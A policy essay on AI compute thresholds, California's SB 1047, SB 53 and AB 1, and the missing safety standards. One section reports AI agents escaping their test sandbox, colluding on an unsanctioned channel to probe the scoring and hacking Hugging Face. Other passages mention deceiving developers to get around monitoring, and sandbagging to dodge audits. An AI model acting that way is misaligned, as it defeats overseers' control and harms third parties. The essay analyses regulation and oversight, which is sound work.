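To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models and divided that share among models of different sizes in line with past trends. The range for 2028 is wide mainly because nobody knows how much of the total the largest training run will use. The forecast also includes models that the AI Act won't cover, since some developers will never offer their models in Europe.

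There seems to be no public count from late 2026. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models at 10^25 or above. It puts xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 above 10^26. Another 22 models might have been above 10^25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. McCandlish's disclosure suggests the true number could be towards the low end, at least if other companies have economised as Anthropic has.

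The 33 models come from only twelve developers, including Google, Meta, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco. The smallest were probably Mistral and Inflection, start-ups that had raised a great deal of money. So until then, the European threshold had largely spared small developers. The growing number of models may be a bigger problem for regulators than for companies. With 77 models above the threshold, each of the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would be responsible for about two, on top of their other work.

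### Missed models and needless checks

Like other triggers, a compute filter can cover a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler say that a low threshold risks needless checks, while a high one risks missing dangerous models.

Failing to evaluate a dangerous model usually costs much more than evaluating a safe one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluation costs $1 million, that a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage if nobody evaluated it, and that an evaluation would lead someone to prevent the damage half the time. Evaluating a dangerous model then saves $5 billion on average. An evaluation is therefore worth its price if the chance that the model is dangerous is more than $1 million ÷ $5 billion, or 1 in 5,000.

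The regulator also learns from a needless check that models of this kind are less worrying than it thought, so it can raise the threshold. But it learns nothing from a model it missed until something goes wrong, and by then copies may be all over the world.

This argument supports a low threshold, but not testing every model. If only 1 small model in 100,000 were dangerous, finding it would take 100,000 evaluations, which would cost $100 billion and save $5 billion. Competent evaluators are also scarce, and a month spent on a harmless model leaves them less time for dangerous ones. A needless check can also cost a provider more than the evaluation, because a provider that crosses the European threshold has to meet cybersecurity and incident-reporting requirements until the Commission accepts that its model shouldn't be covered.

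Missing models like DeepSeek-V3 and the Claude models is the wrong kind of mistake for a threshold to make. Regulators could catch more of them by lowering the threshold. At 3 × 10^24 operations, it would be just low enough to catch DeepSeek-V3, but a developer could cross it for about $2 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so some of the companies the filter was supposed to spare would have to comply.

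### Other triggers

A threshold could move with the frontier instead of staying fixed. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25. That would exclude Model B and probably some of the Claude models. One company's wasteful training run would also raise the threshold for all the others.

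Legislators could also apply a threshold to companies instead of models. A company's accounts show its revenue, and a revenue threshold would protect small firms more directly than a compute threshold does. But a laboratory with rich investors could build a very dangerous model before it had sold anything. Research spending is closer to the source of the danger. It would include the experiments, data and post-training that a count of operations can miss, and it would still cover a company that learned to train its best models cheaply. But it would also cover much harmless research at large companies, and officials would have to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research. Transformer's article objects that the money spent on a particular model is less closely related to its performance than compute is.

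Another possibility is to measure how close a model is to the best ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is at least as good as the best systems of a year earlier. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer could match last year's best model with a tenth of its compute. This definition would cover the new model, but a threshold set at the compute of last year's best models would miss it. R1 would almost certainly have qualified as frontier AI under this definition.

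However, someone has to test a model to find out whether it is within a year of the best. Ordinary benchmarks are much cheaper than tests for dangerous abilities, and Epoch already combines many of them into a single score. In September 2026, the scores were 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch can only score a model once it exists, and a developer who wanted to avoid an audit could train the model to do badly. A model also stops being frontier AI after about a year, even though it can still help an attacker as much as before.

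| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | Harmless cases it would cover | Dangerous models it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Large models with ordinary abilities | Efficient or distilled models |
| Revenue | Once a year | Any model from a successful company | Models from firms with few sales |
| Research spending | Once a year | Minor projects at large companies | Models built cheaply on others' work |
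| Distance from the best models | After the first tests | Strong models without dangerous skills | Specialised or older models |

Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which corrects for better methods by multiplying training compute by the resulting gain in efficiency. If methods have become ten times as efficient since some reference year, Model A's 6.3 × 10^24 operations count as 6.3 × 10^25. But researchers don't agree on how to measure the gain, and nobody could check a company's figure unless the company revealed a good deal about its methods. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but not for regulation.

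Pre-training loss, the error in a model's predictions, reflects improvements in training methods without requiring anyone to estimate them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, since some text is easier to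 predict.

Transformer's article suggests combining triggers, so that a developer must run evaluations if its model exceeds a compute threshold, costs more than a certain amount, or is as capable as the models above the threshold. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge". The last condition would cover DeepSeek-V3 and any efficient Claude model, but a start-up with a surprisingly good model could no longer tell from its own training compute whether the law applied.

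## California's frontier AI law and the 2026 incident it did not cover

California's legislature has passed two bills that used the threshold in Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations, to determine which AI models they covered. The first, SB 1047, combined the threshold with a safety standard, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The second, SB 53, kept the threshold but omitted the standard, and became law in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, and the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

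### SB 1047 and reasonable care

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning a covered model, according to the bill's text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A state agency could have changed the number of operations starting in 2027, and the dollar amounts would have risen with inflation.

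The cost condition could have mattered more than the threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler gave in 2024, renting chips for 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. Model C, the invented model at 1.2 × 10^26, would have cost about $84 million, so the bill would not have covered it, because it fell short of the $100 million condition. Its developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to spend that much, and about twice as many by late 2026 if computing prices kept falling at the rate they cite. Those prices were optimistic, though, and a real model trained with as much compute as Model C might well have cost enough to be covered.

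The developer of a covered model had to be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to take "reasonable care" to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

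Unlike Biden's order, SB 1047 had an acceptance criterion, reasonable care, although it was vague. Courts use this standard to judge drivers and doctors, usually after something has gone wrong, by asking what a careful person would have done. A court judging a surgeon can hear from other surgeons and look at decades of earlier cases. In 2024 only a few companies were building models this large, and no court had judged whether any of them had taken reasonable care, so Model C's developer would have had to guess how much testing was enough.

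Stuart Russell had said that a rule requiring AI to be "safe and controllable" would have no force, and some of that criticism applies here. But reasonable care doesn't require anyone to know how to make a model safe. A developer that skipped a test every competitor ran would have had trouble defending itself, even if the test was imperfect.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) also reports his objection that the bill targeted all large models regardless of risk. An analysis by the California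 State Assembly's privacy committee quotes his demand that any framework "keep pace with the technology itself".

Newsom's objections were mostly to the trigger. He was right that a compute threshold misses small dangerous models and covers large harmless ones, but neither fact shows that reasonable care was too much to ask of the covered companies. Given his objections, one would have expected a second bill with a better trigger and a similar standard.

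### SB 53 and the developer's own criteria

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a new policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, treats compute as an initial filter. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it before release and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

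A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. It must send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

| Model | Training compute | Developer with revenue up to $500 million | Developer with higher revenue |
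|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.3 × 10^24 | no duties | no duties |
| B | 3.6 × 10^25 | no duties | no duties |
| C | 1.2 × 10^26 | report on the model, report incidents | the same, plus publish and follow a safety framework |

The revenue threshold protects small companies without fully exempting their largest models. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law applies to only a handful of companies. It may not cover even those companies' best models, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, by Sam McCandlish's account. In its findings, included in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

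The developer sets the acceptance criteria. It must explain in its framework how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, of one of several listed kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. But it sets no maximum probability, so one developer's framework could allow a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from Model C, while another's could allow one in a thousand. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and gives a reason.

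Earlier drafts of the bill were stronger. According to the California State Assembly (2025), lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and a provision letting the attorney general adjust who was covered. Without that provision, the state can't change the threshold by regulation the way the European Commission can. The Department of Technology recommends updates each year, according to the Governor of California (2025), but legislators must pass them.

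SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions while the state collects evidence that it can use to write better rules. There is a reasonable argument for starting this way. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma in which early rules may be bad and late rules may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's approach is close to Andrew Critch's hope that governments would start a process before they knew exactly what to demand, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence.

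In September 2026, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had violated the law. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said it had not done so for its latest models. If the complaint is right, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the alleged violation is a failure to keep a commitment, so a developer that had never promised such assessments could have released equally dangerous models without breaking that part of the law.

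New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with SB 53 as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Illinois's goes further and requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as a first for a state. Because the law is built around the developer's own framework, auditors will probably measure the developer against that framework. They could then catch a company that did less testing than it promised, but they couldn't fail one for promising only a month of testing unless Illinois or a standards body decided that a month isn't enough.

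### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing the hacking ability of two models when they escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The evaluation group METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened.

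OpenAI disclosed the attack itself. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" could refer to the compute threshold or to the amount of harm that makes an incident reportable. The text of the law shows that the definition of an incident was enough to exclude the attack. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

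- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

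Most people would call the July attack a "loss of control," but nobody seems to have been injured. The attack also resembled one of the events the law counts as a catastrophe, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but it was too small to count unless it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

The best argument for a duty to report is the last item on the list, deception. The agents cooperated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. But an official would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that their behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. I think a lawyer could argue either side.

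The compute threshold may have excluded the attack as well. Every item on the list involves a frontier model, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can't cause a reportable incident. The training compute of the two models does not seem to be public, and the newest models are not always the largest, as GPT-5 showed. But lowering the threshold would not have stopped a developer from arguing that it had nothing to report. Model C is above the threshold, and its developer could still have made that argument if Model C had carried out the same attack with the same results.

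The definition of an incident is also a trigger, since it determines when a developer covered by the compute threshold must report to the state. Most of SB 53's definition requires that harm has already occurred, which makes it a poor way to collect early evidence. American aviation rules, by contrast, require airlines to report an in-flight fire even if no one is hurt, because the next fire may be worse.

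Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of SB 53. Wiener has a good case on incident reporting. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a covered model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased that risk, but it would have had a harder argument to make than under SB 53. However, SB 1047 had the same compute threshold as SB 53, plus the cost condition, so it would not have covered the two models either if they were too small for SB 53.

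The state did not need SB 53 to act against OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded information from the company. In November he sued it, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A court needs some idea of what adequate safeguards would have been to decide whether OpenAI's were inadequate, and SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have raised much the same question.

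### Proposals to move the triggers

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on August 21 it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

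The word "could" would remove the need to wait for injuries. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it may be too narrow. It would apparently exclude an agent that escaped from its test environment and copied itself to a rented server without breaking into anyone's systems. The proposal also does not change the compute threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not count as a frontier model even if it hacked a hospital.

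Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. The law would then cover Model B, and California's threshold would match the European Union's. McCandlish's disclosure strengthens the case for this change.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers. He would have a point about a 10^25 threshold with no revenue test, because by Heim and Koessler's figures, renting the chips for that many operations would now cost about $3.5 million, which many start-ups can raise. But SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If California keeps that line, a start-up that trained Model B would have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework. That is a modest burden for a company that can afford to train Model B.

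On December 7, 2026, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold to 10^25. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, says in *RTFB*, a close reading of it, that its meaningful restrictions fall only on the leading AI companies. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more powerful successor, as a catastrophic risk.

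### Proposals to add checks and standards

AB 1's other main change would be to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). An auditor in OpenAI's offices in July might have learned of the attack without waiting for a report, so the state would depend less on defining an incident correctly.

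The idea has recent official backing. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the governor ordered a review on September 18, two years after vetoing a tougher bill. Four outside experts advised on the review, and the state published the results, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, which include independent testing throughout training, development and release; wider incident reporting; and giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

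According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story from the news service CalMatters, the review recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. None of the recommendations in the story would change the compute threshold, which fits the view that the definition of an incident was a more pressing problem in July than the threshold.

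The review also recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, which now choose and pay their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. Licensing would set standards for auditors' independence and expertise, but it would not define what makes a model safe.

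One recommendation comes closer to a real test because a developer could fail it, which was not true of the reports required under Biden's order. Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, and an inspector could watch whether the model stops. The test would not cover an agent that had copied itself to someone else's computers, since the copy would survive the shutdown of the original. It also measures the developer's control over a model, not how dangerous the model is.

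The most ambitious recommendation is that the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, replacing the part of SB 53 that lets each developer choose its own acceptance criteria. This might also make the compute threshold less important, since the baseline would apply to the developer of Model A as well. But the standards would be hard to write, because the state would have to decide, for example, how long Model C's safeguards must withstand attack before release, and how many successful attacks are too many. The review recommends that the state refer to national and international standards, but the most relevant European one does not seem to exist yet.

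AB 1's full name includes "Safety Standards", but none of the changes in Mowshowitz's short summary sets a result that a model must achieve. Developers would still publish their own frameworks. An evaluator inside the company could check much more thoroughly whether the developer was following its framework, but might have nothing else to judge the developer against.

| Proposed change | Proposed by | What it would alter |
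|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 operations | Anthropic, AB 1 | Trigger: which models the law covers |
| Monitoring for possible hacking during training and tests | OpenAI | Trigger: which incidents count |
| Incident reports within 48 hours | The state's review | Duty |
| Evaluators inside companies | AB 1 | Who checks |
| Demonstrated ability to shut models down | The state's review | Standard for the developer's control |
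| Baseline standards set by the state | The state's review | Standard for safety, not yet written |
| Caps on computing for AI research | SB 27 | Limit |

The last row comes from another December 7 bill, state senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Mowshowitz, it would cap the share of computing that leading companies use for AI research and delay their use of new models for that research. It could also limit how fast capabilities advance. A company could break these limits even with a safe model. Supporters accept this because they think AI may soon improve itself faster than anyone can test it.

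The legislature starts work in earnest on January 4, 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Newsom leaves office that month, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with legislators from January to put the review's recommendations into law (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

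## Whether a threshold answers the demand for a standard or passes it on

When California's review recommended baseline safety standards in November 2026, it was asking for roughly what Stuart Russell had found missing in 2019. In between, Washington, Brussels and Sacramento had all adopted compute thresholds. There is an argument that these never met the demand for a standard and only passed it on to someone else:

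1. The demand was for a way to tell safe models from unsafe ones.
2. A compute threshold sorts models by how much computation went into training them.
3. The duties above the threshold leave the acceptable result to developers, codes of practice or later guidance.
4. So the same demand comes back one step later.

Model C, the invented model at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, crosses the threshold, so its developer runs the tests that the law requires and sends in the results. The official who reads them wants to know whether the model is safe enough to release, as they did before anyone counted operations, and the law still doesn't provide an answer.

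The argument is mostly right, but a defender of thresholds can object to each step. The first three steps don't fully support the last, because it assumes that the official learns nothing useful in the process.

### More than one demand

The first premise treats the demand as a single one, but in 2023 there were several. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), published that July, three months before Biden signed his order, asked governments for processes to set safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and for ways of making companies comply. A compute threshold with a duty to report is a fair attempt at the reporting. Criticizing it for failing to tell safe models from unsafe ones seems misplaced, because that is a job for the safety standards.

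This defends thresholds better than it defends the laws that use them. Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards alongside reporting, and a government can't make companies comply with standards that don't exist. Governments did start on both. Biden's order told the standards agency NIST to work towards industry standards, and the EU's AI Act provides for harmonised ones. But drafters could set a compute threshold straight away, while the standards needed research, so the duties came before the standards.

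The 2023 paper is also imprecise about standards. Under the initial set it proposes, developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, use the assessment in deciding whether to release it, and monitor it afterwards. These steps are sensible, but they don't include an assessment result that should stop a release. A pressure equipment law written this way would require a pressure test without specifying the pressure. So the first premise is true of Russell, who wanted requirements precise enough for a system to fail them, but only partly true of the people who promoted thresholds, because much of what they called a standard was a procedure.

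### Dangers that nobody has listed

A defender of compute thresholds can argue that sorting models by compute is more than a poor substitute for sorting them by safety. A safety standard tests only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones. An inspector who tested only for hacking and pathogens would pass a model whose dangerous ability was rigging financial markets. A compute threshold doesn't need a list of dangers, because it triggers scrutiny of the largest new models, where an unlisted ability would probably appear first.

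At least one person building these models takes the possibility seriously. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" from models somewhat better than today's. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*

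This is a good reason to look closely at large models, and no standard could replace that scrutiny. But somebody still has to judge what the testers find. If they discover an alarming new ability in Model C, the official faces the same question again, and it is harder to answer because there isn't even an agreed test. The reply also depends on new abilities appearing first in the largest training runs, which has become less certain since Anthropic advanced the frontier with models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

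### Duties without a passing result

The third premise has the most evidence behind it. Developers choose in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how they might measure one. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to the model, and compare how often they succeed. If 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it, the model adds 15 percentage points. Measuring that increase is hard, but the measurement can't establish whether 15 points is too many, so in practice the developer decides.

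At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors". *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, in Tech Policy Press, calls the companies' frameworks welcome but insufficient, because they differ in scope, their methods are ambiguous and no outsider can really hold the companies to account. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, objects that California's law doesn't require developers to mitigate catastrophic risk. The law holds developers only to what their own frameworks promise.

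A regulator can still punish a company for skipping a test that these duties require, even if no one has defined a passing result. An order to run certain tests and hand over the results is precise enough to enforce, unlike Russell's "safe and controllable". But it gives the regulator no grounds to act against a company that tests carefully, finds a serious danger and proceeds anyway.

There is also a respectable case for leaving the result open at first. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares regulation by high-level principles with regulation by specific rules. One sample principle is that frontier AI systems should be "safe and secure", which is close to the phrase Russell rejected. A sample rule is that developers must evaluate their systems for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are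 easier and less expensive to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who isn't sure what companies ought to be doing.

They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies follow them, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. Over time, regulation would rely more on rules. On this view, the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk, which specifies no number, is a reasonable start.

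The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better for someone who disputes them. Several still look sound at the end of 2026. Risks are changing quickly, many safety practices are new, regulators have limited expertise and access, and developers are better placed than officials to invent new precautions. Large developers can presumably also tolerate some legal uncertainty, though a start-up may find it harder.

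The most important assumption here is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This may be true, just as people can recognise bad driving without being able to write a highway code. But regulators still need some idea of what is adequate. A regulator comparing two companies' frameworks can at least ask why one allows what the other forbids, which is easy and useful. If both frameworks are too lax, the comparison won't reveal it.

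The remaining assumption is that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so oversight has to be close. Governments have been quicker to adopt the loose requirements than the close oversight. California's lawmakers dropped audits from SB 53, and the EU's AI Office began enforcement with a small evaluation unit. Schuett and colleagues recommended both parts and explicitly advised against leaving companies to assess their own work, which is what happens when a government adopts only the loose requirements.

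More specific rules might not provide a safety standard anyway. The chapter's sample rules specify what a developer must do, such as fine-tune models with human feedback. A law could specify even the number of testers and the hours they must spend without setting a result that a model must reach.

### What the reports have produced since 2023

Thresholds might pass on the demand for a standard and still leave regulators better able to meet it. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, makes this argument most fully. It treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later rules. When lawmakers next face the demand for a standard, they will have read the companies' reports and can write a better one than they could have in 2023.

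Three years have passed since Biden's order, long enough for a first check, and evidence has accumulated. According to the Carnegie report, serious dangers that used to be hypothetical are now documented, such as models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Yet little of the public evidence seems to have come from a legal duty to report. Companies' answers under Biden's order were confidential, and OpenAI itself disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face.

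Regulators may learn less than they should even from the incidents that companies report. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. To turn an accident into a standard, someone has to find out which safeguard failed and by how much. If the developer has deleted the AI agents' messages, the state will know little more than that something went wrong.

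Governments have so far turned little of the evidence into standards. Most of the changes made or proposed since the attack concern triggers and duties, such as a lower compute threshold or faster incident reports. California's baseline standards are the main exception, but they are still a recommendation.

Meanwhile, on September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the companies had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

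The companies have left much to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed. OpenAI specified preemption, which would stop states from making their own laws, in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set the thresholds or who would carry out the assessments. "Most of what would make the regime function has yet to be built", the institute concluded, and policymakers would have to do much of that work.

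It is too early to call the Carnegie report's hope mistaken. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and the AI Office got its enforcement powers in August. The report calls SB 53 a first step and recommends stronger evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. But part of a standard is a judgment about how many failures the public should tolerate, which evidence can't settle even when incident reports show how often safeguards fail. Regulators in other industries have far longer records to draw on, yet they have set limits a thousandfold apart.

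Compute thresholds passed the demand for a standard on, mostly to developers. Governments now face it again, with somewhat more information than they had in 2023. Whether this was an evasion or a reasonable delay depends on whether the law makes someone responsible for eventually setting a standard. The AI Act does this fairly well, because the European Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. SB 53 leaves the matter to a future legislature, which may not take it up.

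### Achiam, Shavit and the missing standards

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam, a long-time OpenAI researcher, made a sharper version of the complaint, saying that the AI safety community had backed compute thresholds instead of developing standards that anyone could use. Yo Shavit, who has also worked at OpenAI and earlier studied how governments could verify large training runs, defended the thresholds.

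Achiam is right that a government that wanted a usable standard for frontier models in June 2026 could not have found one to adopt. It is less clear that the work on thresholds was the reason. Leonie Koessler wrote one of the main defences of compute thresholds with Lennart Heim, and in the same year she led an attempt to work out risk thresholds with Schuett and Anderljung. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also worked on *From Principles to Rules*. Some of the people who promoted compute as a filter were therefore also trying to develop standards, and they said they didn't know enough to set the numbers.

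Achiam's charge could still be true of the politics. A community with limited influence has to choose what to ask legislators for, and legislators who have put a number in a statute may feel they have dealt with the problem. American states copied the 10^26 figure from Biden's order, and none has added a result that models must achieve to pass. But the realistic alternative in 2023 was probably no duty at all, since nobody had a standard ready for Congress to adopt instead.

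Like the laws, Achiam's suggested alternative wording would trigger an evaluation without specifying what result passes. It could be a better trigger than a count of operations, but once the evaluation was finished, neither Model C's developer nor the government could tell from the wording whether the results were acceptable.

A critic of thresholds, free to choose any wording, arrived at the same kind of rule. This counts against the idea that the field would have had a standard by now if it had cared less about compute. It doesn't refute Achiam, since people can notice that a standard is missing without being able to supply one.

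### Limits with a safety condition attached

Some proposals from late 2026 would do more than trigger a test. They would stop a developer at a measured point until a safety condition was met. If precise enough, that condition would be an acceptance criterion.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the clearest example. It proposes common limits that would hold developers at an agreed level, measured partly by pre-training loss, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on internal code kept out of training. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 is a perplexity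 of e^0.99, or about 2.7 tokens. Models began resolving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 2.0 tokens.

Companies would first have to agree on how to measure the loss. As Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same passage. One splits it into 100 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 80. The other splits it into 130 tokens, so the same total is 0.62 per token. The second model would appear to be well past a limit of 0.68, while the first wouldn't have reached it. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the companies would still need a common text that none of them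 had trained on.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Comparing companies is difficult, loss is detached from evaluations that anyone could act on, it misses progress made after pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go. They add that a company could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

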